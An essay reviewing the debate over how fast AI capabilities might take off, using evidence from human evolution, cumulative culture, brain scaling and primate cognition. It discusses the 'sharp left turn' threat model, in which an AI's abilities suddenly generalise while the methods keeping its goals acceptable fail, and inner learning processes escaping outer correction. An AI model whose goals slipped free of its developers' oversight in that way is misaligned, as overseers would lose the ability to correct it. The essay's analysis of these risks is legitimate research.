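In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo tries to test Christiano's argument by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. He puts the probability at about 50 per cent. He asks about culture rather than science because early forms of it are easier to recognise. He thinks chimpanzees have good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and good social skills, such as reading others' emotions, but seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. No non-human animal has even a simple language, although parrots can form words perfectly well.

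He considers three possible explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important, calling the numbers "very very rough":

- Advanced cultural skills are not much use to an animal whose other skills are below the human level (40 per cent).
- Selection does not directly favour cultural skills in such animals (45 per cent).
- Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire (15 per cent).

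Work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass between individuals supports the idea that culture is of little use below a certain level. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q, the skill goes through an average of 1/(1 − q) copying attempts, including the one that fails. That is ten attempts when q is 90 per cent and twenty when it is 95 per cent. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. Ngo also mentions Robin Dunbar's view that human brains grew to cope with larger social groups, in which culture might be more useful. In either case, culture would become useful quite suddenly, which Ngo takes as support for the idea that AI could also improve quickly.

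Christiano's argument fits best with the idea that selection did not favour cultural skills. Language needs both speakers and listeners, it exposes listeners to lies, and speakers who share useful information may get nothing back. These problems could have kept selection from favouring early culture even where it would have helped the species. Ngo has doubts, because altruism faces similar problems yet exists in chimpanzees and other animals. Altruism may have started among relatives and spread from there, and Laland suggests language did the same. Ngo still gives this explanation the most weight of the three, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

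The complexity explanation is the hardest to assess. Human infants are very good at learning language, and this may have required a long period of earlier selection for general cognitive ability. If so, a mind that already has the right foundations could gain some important skills quickly. Ngo counts this as evidence for a fast takeoff too, even if developers are always trying to build more useful systems. He therefore puts 55 per cent on explanations that make sudden gains in AI more likely and 45 per cent on the one that fits Christiano's view.

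Ngo also looked for other leaps that evolution might have missed for a long time. Multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many animal groups over 500 million years ago, seemed plausible candidates. Invasive species and runaway sexual selection also bring rapid change, but he thinks this happens because the objective changes, not because a species quickly becomes fitter in a fixed environment. This slightly supports Christiano's view, since it shows that a change in what selection favours can have abrupt results even without a sudden gain in fitness in a fixed environment.

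Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the way Ngo frames the question. In the comments collected in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, he describes a physics student who has to learn abstract algebra for a research project. The student learns the algebra quickly because years of physics have provided a lot of relevant practice. A graph of the student's skill would show a sharp jump in algebra but not in physics. It would be odd to call the earlier lack of algebra an oversight, because the student was trying to learn physics.

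Shah says the same of natural selection, which favoured reproductive fitness rather than culture. He asks Ngo whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly more culture would have more offspring. If not, selection would not favour the mutation, however valuable culture might be to a future civilisation. Ngo replies that culture eventually brings huge gains in fitness, so one can describe evolution either as not selecting for culture or as selecting badly for fitness. Shah accepts that this description isn't wrong but thinks it does little to help predict AI, because people are far better than evolution at working towards distant goals.

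They come closest to a test when Ngo imagines breeding monkeys. In each generation, the breeder keeps those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until they finally build one. Shah expects the monkeys to improve much more continuously than our ancestors did, provided the breeder can reward early signs of intelligence or culture. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as ours. Nobody can run the experiment, but it removes the late change in selection and leaves only the question of whether there are cliffs. Shah's condition matters because a breeder who rewarded only finished civilisations would have nothing to select, like the developers in the model who select for usefulness below its threshold.

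Another commenter tried to combine Ngo's estimates. Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that no simple change would greatly improve animal culture, and a 70 per cent chance that AI developers won't continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. The commenter calculated that if either would defeat Christiano's argument, the argument has an 85 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.5 × 0.3). Yet Ngo had reported only a small shift in opinion towards a very fast takeoff.

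The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent, but Ngo thinks they are closely linked. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent. A deeper problem, raised in the same thread, is that if simple changes to chimpanzees do bring huge gains, this might support a fast takeoff, because simple changes to AI systems might do the same. Yudkowsky and Christiano can both accept that such changes exist, but they disagree about whether a process that had been selecting for usefulness would have found smaller gains earlier.

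### Yudkowsky's charge of ignorance

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that developers who aim at generality should see a somewhat different curve from the one evolution followed, but he objects that Christiano never says what the new curve looks like. As Yudkowsky describes it, Christiano argues that capabilities jumped under evolution, but developers will be doing something different, so perhaps capabilities won't jump again. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, which assumes smooth progress by default because nobody knows what would happen instead. One could just as well assume a fast takeoff and then find fault with each argument for a slow one.

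He wants someone to explain the human jump using curves that relate investment to results, and then to explain how those curves change when people are building AI. He asked for this in 2013, when Yudkowsky proposed that each side formalise its curves and state which versions history had already ruled out.

The two-trait model shows that Christiano's argument can be put in this form, but also that the charge is partly right. The model's numbers are invented, and if a threshold is added, it predicts a jump even for developers who aim at ability. Christiano has weakened one reason to expect a jump, but he has a separate reason for expecting smooth progress, which is the usual pattern in human technology. Intelligence might be very unlike other technologies, he argues, but the difference between evolution's targets and ours is a simpler explanation of what happened to our ancestors. That is an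 argument from experience rather than ignorance, though it is only as good as the comparison between AI and other technologies. Yudkowsky's curves don't settle the matter either, since they put limits on the returns in fitness, not in ability.

Yudkowsky also finds it "very plausibly true" that AI will become general at an earlier stage than our ancestors did, with a simpler brain than a chimpanzee's. He denies that this guarantees a gradual takeoff. After an exciting result, a project might use a hundred times as much computing power on the same design, and nothing in Christiano's argument shows that the next big step would take years. An AI that had only just become general might also write code and do exact arithmetic far better than any early hominid could. So even if a weak form of generality arrived early, as Christiano predicts, the system as a whole might not be weak for long.

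In the conversation that followed, Christiano argued that AI should overtake human researchers at about the time it improves AI as fast as they do. He said that expecting AI to arrive already doubling its abilities every ten seconds would be like expecting cultural evolution to have been infinitely fast from the start. He thought the natural prediction was that culture would overtake biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominid history that had happened.

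If culture sped up continuously, there must have been such a time, even if nobody can date it. But it could have been very short compared with the millions of years before it. Yudkowsky points out that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is almost no time in evolutionary terms, but it is some 400 human generations. So whether the human jump looks sudden depends partly on whether we measure it against genetic change or against people learning from one another, which is much faster.

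## The view that the human jump came from passing on what is learned

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) attributes the human jump to a change outside the individual brain, when our ancestors began to pass on some of what they learned instead of losing nearly all of it at every death. He argues that human evolution does not imply a "sharp left turn" from AIs. The phrase comes from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields, while the methods that kept its goals acceptable stop working. Only the sudden gain in ability bears on takeoff speed.

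### Learning that dies with the learner

According to Pope, animals in most species learn throughout their lives, and the brains of a single generation together take many billions of small learning steps. What they learned is lost when they die, and the next generation starts from the beginning. Genes are the only link between generations, and selection changes their frequencies very slowly.

Human generations go through the same cycle, except that people teach the young some of what they know before they die. Learning is so much faster than selection that passing on even a small part of what is learned makes a huge difference. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. On those figures, a person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters the shared stock of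 knowledge, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

The comparison is crude. A brain update and a generation of selection are different things, though Pope thinks the brain's step probably achieves more. Young animals also mostly relearn what their parents learned, so preserving much of what is lost when an animal dies would save effort without adding anything new. But the estimate leaves a lot of room for error. Even if only one part in ten million of the learning survived, culture would still be more than 100 times as fast as genetic selection.

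Pope believes that the abilities of individual ancestors rose smoothly as their brains grew or worked better, and that this made little difference until knowledge could accumulate. He attributes the breadth of human ability, which is Yudkowsky's main evidence, to science and other shared work that widened the range of things there were to learn, much as developers widen a model's training data, and not to a small change in the brain. But a chimpanzee raised among physicists does not become a physicist, so the brain must also be able to use the data. Pope's account depends on brains having gained that ability gradually, which he states but does not demonstrate.

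An AI developer who copied evolution would train a vast number of small models from nothing, adjust the design slightly, and delete them all. Real developers get more for their money by training one large model, which keeps what it learns in its parameters. They do usually start the next model from scratch, which seems to lose what the last one learned, much as a death would. Pope answers that each leading model uses many times more computation than the one before. If it uses ten times as much, recovering the computation behind every earlier model would add only 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 per cent, which is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

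For an AI to jump for the same reason as humans did, Pope argues, a developer would have to

- deliberately create an inner learning process whose own target makes no mention of human values or objectives;
- give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process that builds it;
- let it run freely, with no supervision or correction from the outer process.

Pope thinks such a lopsided division of computation would be a terrible idea even for someone who cared only about ability, because it is inefficient. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for training models to learn quickly, used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of that inner computation. Pope still allows for a fast takeoff by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research, but he expects a smaller relative jump because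 there is no comparable store of wasted learning to start using.

### Copying accuracy and thresholds

Pope says little about why culture took off in only one lineage. Models of social learning suggest that this depends heavily on transmission fidelity, which *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* defines as how much information survives when one individual learns from another. Shared attention, language and teaching may all have raised fidelity.

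In the single line of learners described earlier, where each copies a skill correctly with probability p, raising p from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the life of the skill. There is still no threshold, and every skill eventually disappears unless copying is perfect. This fits the title of Enquist, Strimling and colleagues' 2010 paper, *One cultural parent makes no culture*.

A threshold appears once learners have more than one chance to pick up a skill. Suppose each young animal watches two adults and can learn the skill from either, with accuracy p. While the skill is rare, each holder passes it to 2p learners on average. If p is below 0.5, the skill dies out. Above 0.5, it spreads until a share (2p − 1)/p² of the population has it. That share rises from zero at p = 0.5 to 56 per cent at p = 0.6.

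Human culture also grew in content, so we need a model of the whole stock of knowledge. Suppose each generation keeps a share p of the skills it inherits and adds one of its own. The stock settles at 1/(1 − p) skills, where losses cancel additions. If people also combine old skills into new ones, so that each generation adds a further 7 per cent of the stock, it settles at a higher level, 1/(1 − p − 0.07). If p + 0.07 exceeds 1, the stock grows without limit.

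| Share of skills each generation keeps | Ceiling without combination | Ceiling with combination |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | About 8 |
| 90% | 10 | About 33 |
| 92% | 12.5 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | None |

The 7 per cent is an invented figure, but the pattern does not depend on it. A small gain in accuracy, somewhere between 92 and 95 per cent, turns a fixed body of knowledge into one that grows without limit. Growth is slow at first by human standards, since at 95 per cent a stock of 33 skills takes about 128 generations, or some 3,200 years, to reach 1,000. This would look like an explosion to someone studying fossils, although brains need not have changed much.

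Accuracy also matters most in more realistic models. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, found that accurate transmission was the main driver of accumulation, and that combining existing traits mattered more than inventing or modifying them. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once accuracy passed 85 per cent, provided that most individuals already learned from others. If most started out learning alone, which the researchers consider more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100 per cent. They add that their assumptions were biased against social learning, which may exaggerate the result.

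Some experiments also support this view. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers made paper aeroplanes or baskets and passed their methods on. Improvements built up more readily when people could teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. People didn't need to understand why a method worked, as long as they copied the successful ones.

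These results make it easy to believe that a small change could have had enormous effects, as Yudkowsky thinks, although the effects would be in the society rather than in any one member's mind. They do not prove that our ancestors crossed such a threshold when they pulled ahead.

### Culture in other animals

An obvious objection to Pope's history is that animals had culture long before humans did. Chimpanzees, chaffinches, killer whales and some fish learn techniques by watching each other, according to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that successive generations of pigeons improve their flight routes, which researchers have often counted as a simple form of cumulative culture. A beaver can inherit a dam, so death never destroyed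 everything an animal had achieved. If evolution had already produced so many ways to pass things on between generations, it is odd that the enormous gains Pope describes did not appear for hundreds of millions of years.

Pope answers that the animal channels were saturated. They give each generation a head start over what its genes alone provide, but that head start stays roughly the same size. Only human culture carried an ever-growing volume of knowledge, so fast learning could add to the rate of progress only in humans. The stock model shows how this can happen, since a species below the threshold that has reached its ceiling of ten skills will still have ten a million years later.

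This corrects the description of the jump but leaves its cause open. Jan Kulveit, whose reply to Pope is summarised in *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, points out that there is no agreement on the cause. Symbolic language, accurate imitation and new social structures are all candidates. If the capacity to transmit knowledge grew bit by bit, Pope's gradual picture still holds. But the capacity may have existed long before humans discovered something particular to transmit, such as the first simple language, and that discovery could have been sudden. Present-day children's talent for absorbing knowledge can't settle the question, because selection has had thousands of generations to produce it since culture became important.

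*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) offers an explanation that does not depend on a lucky discovery. Accurate social learning may evolve only under stricter conditions than less accurate social learning. That would explain why many animals learn from each other but very few build on what they learn. The explanation also fits Christiano's view, because in most species selection would not have favoured the accuracy that cumulative culture requires.

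Pope does not have to choose between these triggers. He needs only the weaker claim that a jump as large as ours requires a large store of wasted learning, whatever sets it off. Doubts about the origin of culture therefore weaken his explanation of the jump more than his claim that AI training lacks such a store. A more serious version of the objection is that culture may itself have been a new search process, in which ideas varied, competed and spread across many brains at once. On that view, much of the gain came from the search rather than from saving what individuals had learned, and AI systems might begin a similar search even if their training wasted nothing.

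### How much the jump counts as evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope's conditions for an AI jump are too demanding. He says it makes no difference whether a developer creates an inner learning process deliberately. The inner process must do the relevant work better than the outer one, but he sees no reason why it must be billions of times more powerful. It could also run under supervision, if the supervisor is too weak to control it.

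Pope replies that he was describing a jump with the same causes as the human one, not listing every way an AI could jump. This answers the complaint about the conditions, but it does less to answer Mowshowitz's other objection, that Pope's own routes to a fast takeoff resemble culture. AI systems that improve AI training are like people who find better ways to teach, and AI systems that gather their own training data are like parents who prepare lessons for their children. Mowshowitz asks why such a loop should be weaker than the human one if many copies of an AI can do research as well as people and much faster. The lack of a store of old learning doesn't settle this, because a new loop can produce new knowledge.

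He also rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop through slow, steady gains, he argues, anyone who knew that history would surely think an AI jump less likely. So our actual history must make a jump at least a little more likely. Pope replies that such a slow history is close to impossible, because brains learn so much faster than selection that a jump was bound to follow once learning could accumulate. In the earlier bound from Bayes' rule, this puts p, the probability of seeing a jump even if intelligence has no cliff, at nearly 1.

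The two arguments are compatible. Suppose the probability of a jump was 99 per cent if intelligence has a cliff and 95 per cent if it doesn't. Then seeing a jump multiplies the odds on a cliff by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, whereas seeing no jump would have cut them to a fifth (0.01/0.05). On these figures, the real history is very weak evidence for a cliff, although Mowshowitz's imaginary history would have been strong evidence against one. His thought experiment refutes the title of Pope's essay if the title is taken literally, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong. This conclusion depends on the 95 per cent figure, and nobody can defend so high a figure with confidence without knowing what set off cumulative culture.

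### Learning that feeds on itself

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI development, but finds this less reassuring than Pope does. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he divides the analogy into three claims: that an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, that the outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and that the inner algorithm is an AGI that runs without further help from the outer one. Byrnes can imagine AGI that fits two of these claims but does not expect all three to hold at once.

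One of his reasons is how long each trial would take. If the inner algorithm has to learn about the world from scratch, a trial could last weeks or months, or even more than a year. An automated search could then run so few trials that it might get only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune some settings but not to invent a learning algorithm. Programmers would look at each result, work out what went wrong and change the design themselves rather than wait decades for the search to finish. Engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings similarly studied birds and aerodynamics instead of evolving a design through automated search.

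Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning while it works. A person who thinks about a problem for ten minutes uses insights from the first five minutes in the next five, and still has them afterwards. GPT-3 could use the text in its context window, but its parameters did not change after training.

By 2025 this kind of learning had become central to Byrnes's disagreement with Pope. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that scientific and cultural progress has three requirements. People must generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them in an open-ended way. He says Pope's argument covers only the first requirement. People transmit a great deal while other animals transmit very little, and language models are already more like people in this respect. But a system that passes ideas on without selecting the good ones will also pass on more and more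 nonsense.

His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could also keep improving, because the rules determined who had won each game. Software that checks formal proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics. Human mathematicians built their subject without such software, relying on a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. People can use that sense in any field, including those where no program can check the answer, such as law and military strategy, and it improves with practice.

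Pope suggests that an AI might improve rapidly by gathering new data very quickly. Byrnes thinks this overstates the importance of data. Experiments are necessary, but somebody has to decide which ones to run and what the results mean, and some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. He also denies that humans made a one-time gain when they began to accumulate knowledge, since they still use the same process to discover new things.

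In the stock model, Pope focuses on p, the share of knowledge that survives, while Byrnes is more concerned with how much new knowledge the existing stock helps to produce. Knowledge grows without limit if the two add up to more than 1. An AI that stored everything perfectly would therefore need its stock to produce only a little new knowledge, provided what it stored was sound. So AI could cross the threshold without any store of wasted learning, if a better method gave it the judgement it had lacked. Byrnes would bet that this transition takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

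### New channels for AI systems

In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree, though he left open that OpenAI's unreleased models were beginning to acquire them. Models could often tell whether an idea made sense. But a model that corrected a mistaken belief in conversation kept the correction only within its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, whereas a person can drop such a belief for good. This is similar to the waste Pope describes in animals, except that it happens when people use the model, not during training.

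Reinforcement learning on chains of thought recovers some of what would otherwise be lost. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers set problems with known answers, reward the chains that lead to correct ones, and adjust the parameters so that similar reasoning becomes more likely. In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader asks whether very long chains meet his conditions for a human-like jump. The two cases are similar in that a model may do a great deal of thinking before its answer is scored once, just as an animal does a lifetime of learning before selection acts on how many offspring it left.

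Another commenter replies that training can also respond to the content of a chain, whereas selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also does not start from nothing after each attempt. Pope's human generation contains 1.2 billion updates, about 25,000 times the number of steps in a 50,000-step chain. Training on chains does turn temporary reasoning into lasting ability, but developers do this throughout training, so no large backlog builds up. It works best where someone can check the answers. Byrnes reports that the early reasoning models improved on new science and mathematics problems, and that he had heard they became slightly worse at poetry.

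*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes comparing such methods by their "slack", meaning how far an inner learning process can go before the outer one corrects it. Evolution left brains enormous slack. Training with human feedback on every output leaves very little, and a system that rewrites its own learning process could have a lot. The term is useful for sorting methods, but a commenter doubts that measuring slack would end the dispute, because finding a lot might persuade Pope's side, but finding little would not satisfy Yudkowsky's.

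Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its parameters while in use, would let the model retain what it learns from that use, which ordinary chatbots do not do. If a company uses as much computation to run a model as it used to train it, retaining everything from those runs could at most double the computation that has gone into the model's learning, a small gain by Pope's standard. But computation is a poor measure of what users can teach a model. An engineer may explain how a particular machine fails, a fact that may appear nowhere in the training data. Many such facts could make the model much more useful, but it would learn them only as fast as people and experiments supplied them.

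The closest parallel to culture in AI is an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, which writes notes for later sessions or for other copies of itself. Digital text can be copied exactly, so these systems avoid the copying errors that limit animal traditions. But a model can read only so much at once, and false or useless notes will accumulate unless some process removes them. In science, textbooks drop refuted ideas, and the next generation learns from the corrected version. Without that kind of revision, notes are a new but limited way to pass on what is learned.

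They could still reproduce Pope's mechanism on a small scale. Another comment under the same post imagines an AI whose copies think privately for a long time before they begin to exchange memos. The memos would then give every copy access to what the others had learned separately. Agents that share their findings from the start would not build up this backlog of unshared learning.

Researchers could test whether shared notes have crossed the threshold by fixing a model's parameters, letting a group of agents work for months with a common set of notes, and measuring how well they did on new problems. If performance levelled off, the notes would be doing for AI roughly what traditions do for chimpanzees. If it kept rising in fields where no program can check the answers, the agents would have all three of Byrnes's ingredients.

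## What selection acted on in human ancestry

Each of the three positions depends on a claim about biology. Yudkowsky's holds only if a fairly small change in the brain had very broad effects. Christiano's holds only if selection turned towards general intelligence late in our ancestry, and Pope's only if individual ability rose smoothly until people could accumulate knowledge. Researchers cannot test our ancestors' intelligence directly, so the evidence comes from skulls, counts of brain cells and tests on living animals.

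### The pace of brain growth

According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, and *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 millilitres at its peak in the late Palaeolithic. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts *Australopithecus* at about 450 millilitres, so most of this fourfold increase came in the past three million years. The growth was quick by geological standards, but an increase from 450 to 1,500 millilitres over that time works out at an average of only about a thousandth of one per cent per 25-year generation.

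That average doesn't show whether brains grew within each species or large-brained species replaced small-brained ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested the two possibilities using 285 fossil skulls. For each skull, they recorded the average age of its species and how long before or after that average the individual had lived. If replacement had driven the growth, the average age of a species should predict its brain size, after allowing for body mass. They found no such effect, but later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. The number of times a lineage had split made no significant difference either.

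Brain growth also sped up. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel's team concludes that no single, constant pressure drove the growth, and thinks feedback between brains and culture, technology, language or social life could explain the acceleration.

The body masses are their weakest data. The team had no estimate from the same individual for 184 of the 285 skulls, so they drew a value at random from the species' known range, narrowed by period and region where they had enough fossils. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different draws and different plausible family trees, and tried 24 versions of the model. The pattern held, so the gaps in the data probably did not create it.

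*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* had earlier reported long periods without brain growth, both in single regions and across the Old World. This conflicts less with Püschel and colleagues' account than it seems to, because a line fitted through skulls scattered over hundreds of thousands of years will slope upwards even if the growth came in bursts. Püschel and colleagues therefore have better evidence that brains grew within species than that the growth was smooth. A more serious worry is that current species labels often predict brain volume badly. If some fossils are assigned to the wrong species, a trend within species is hard to interpret, although the team did vary the most doubtful assignments.

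*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* provides separate support for the acceleration. It compares models of how hominid brains grew relative to bodies, using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Accelerating growth in a consistent direction scored −23.38, and directional growth at a steady pace scored −17.56. The difference of 5.82 makes the accelerating model about e^(5.82/2), or 18, times as well supported. But it is only about twice as well supported as a model with acceleration and no consistent direction, which scored −21.93.

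Brain growth was not inevitable, even in our own genus. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 millilitres and still made sophisticated tools. Brain volume is therefore only a rough guide to what a hominid could do.

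### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by turning brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives a figure of about 86 billion neurons for humans, against an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, her group argues that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. Its mass and its ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere are what one would expect of a primate brain with that many neurons, and only the total number is unusual. The group suggests that human ancestors escaped a limit on energy that still constrains the brains of other apes.

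Elephants are a problem for any account based on the total number of neurons in the brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours. So the claim still holds if only neurons in the cortex count. That refinement is reasonable, given what the cortex does, but it changes the measure after the simpler one failed.

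Estimates of the number of neurons in the human cortex vary widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. Some of this variation may be measurement error. If it is real, the difference among healthy people is not far short of the threefold difference in total neurons between humans and chimpanzees, yet no healthy person differs as much from other people in ability as a chimpanzee does. More neurons may have been necessary for what humans achieved, but the number alone probably doesn't explain it.

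A brain of this kind may not need many genetic changes. Early in development, the cells that will produce neurons divide in two, so each extra round of division doubles their number. Going from 28 to 86 billion neurons takes about 1.6 extra doublings, if nothing else changes. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, in which one phase of cell division lasted 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 in chimpanzee cells. It suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have helped to enlarge our brain by prolonging growth before birth.

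This supports Yudkowsky's view that the change to the design was small. Selection still took about three million years to make it, presumably because a larger brain also needs more food and a longer childhood. An engineer who found a similar change might be able to make it faster.

### What drove the growth

Biologists have proposed that large brains evolved to cope with life in groups, with finding food, or with learning from others. Researchers usually compare these explanations by checking which features of a species' life go with a large brain. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that brain size in primates is consistently linked to ecology, especially diet, and found some evidence for a link to social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* tested 11 features of primate life and found that species that travel further each day have larger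 brains. Population density, a rough measure of how demanding social life is, had a weaker effect than travel on the whole brain, but about as strong an effect on the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain.

Such correlations can't show whether a fruit diet or a large brain came first, since a large brain may be what allows an animal to find scattered fruit. They also do little to explain why brains grew so much larger in one lineage than in the rest.

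In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner used a model of energy use to investigate why humans evolved large brains. In the model, a growing individual divides its energy among brain, body and reproductive tissue. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it supports skills that help the individual obtain more. The individual may face environmental challenges alone or with partners, and may compete with other individuals or alongside its group against other groups. Brains and bodies of human size evolved in the model when about 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. These percentages are the mix that best reproduces modern humans, so they depend on the model's assumptions about what skills are for and how quickly their benefits diminish.

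*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models how brain size evolved as well as the size it reached. Starting from brains and bodies about the size of an australopithecine's, the model reproduces the sizes of seven hominid species and major patterns of human development. In the model, selection favours ovarian follicles at a late stage of development, just before they release an egg, and brain size increases because the two traits are genetically correlated. In the breeder's equation, this increase comes entirely through the covariances in G, with no contribution from direct selection on brain size.

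This result makes the large human brain a by-product, but evolution can still favour a by-product in this technical sense, so the result supports Christiano less than it seems to. The correlation appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging ecology and something like cumulative culture, which suggests that it depends on what brains are good for. If a larger brain brings in more food, and the food supports more follicles, then thinking well matters to reproduction even though brain size has no direct effect on it.

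In the two-trait example, general ability began to rise faster late on because selection changed direction. In this model, a change in ecology or culture could have the same effect by altering how closely two traits are linked, even while selection continued to favour the same thing.

The large human brain evolved only once, and nobody can repeat the process. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, therefore propose stating each explanation as a model that predicts brain and body sizes, and choosing between models by how well they match the data. The method is sensible, but the sizes of six or seven species are little data to test a model against. A good fit will be stronger evidence once someone has modelled the rival explanations the same way and found that they fit worse.

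### General ability in other animals

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, known as *g*, accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in test scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the search for this pattern in other animals. If mice and monkeys also have it, general ability is much older than our lineage, and selection could have been acting on it long before hominids appeared.

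The evidence for a general factor is strongest in mice. In most studies, one factor explains roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the variation between individuals, and mice that score highly on it also tend to have better working memory and attention. Results for apes are mixed. One team gave 13 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor with a heritability of 53 per cent, so genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it. Other researchers found no clear general factor in 106 chimpanzees, or in 99 animals from seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues suspect that the samples were too small, and that sorting the tasks into categories beforehand affected some of the results.

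Comparisons between species show a clearer pattern. Across 62 primate species, one factor explained 65 per cent of the variation in reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, getting at hidden food and tactical deception, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. Another analysis of similar data found that the abilities most closely tied to this factor had evolved faster than the others, which Burkart's team takes as a sign that selection favoured general ability itself. These findings are a problem for Christiano's view that selection mostly ignored technology and culture. Tool use and social learning are early forms of both, and they seem to have increased together with brain size in many primates.

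Several of the published replies dispute what a general factor means. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call it a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of the animal. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

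A small example shows why they may be right. Suppose a mind has ten unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on six of them. Any two tests must then share at least two abilities, so their scores will correlate at 0.33 (2/6) or higher. A statistician would find a general factor even though the mind has no general ability. Burkart and colleagues accept that the factor needs independent checks. In mice, training working memory raised scores on the general factor, which fits a real shared process better than an overlap between tests. Hardly anyone has carried out such checks in primates.

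It is also unclear whether selection favours general ability in the wild. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a link with survival, but *General cognitive performance declines with female age* finds that, in a wild bird species, females with higher general scores were less successful at raising chicks. One study of bowerbirds found that males with higher scores mated more, but another did not. The heritability of 53 per cent in chimpanzees means that selection could act on general ability, but does not show that it has.

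Burkart and colleagues suggest why general intelligence might be uncommon even though every species could benefit from it. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and general ability helps only after an animal has learned something useful with it. Young animals that can learn from experienced adults gain useful skills more reliably from the same amount of tissue. Selection should therefore favour larger brains mainly in species that already learn socially, provided they can also survive growing up slowly. On this account, social learning partly explains why general intelligence evolved at all, and it is also a way to increase that intelligence afterwards.

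### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared individual minds before schooling had much chance to shape them. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have done better than the apes on every kind of task. The researchers expected them to do better only on social tasks.

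| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
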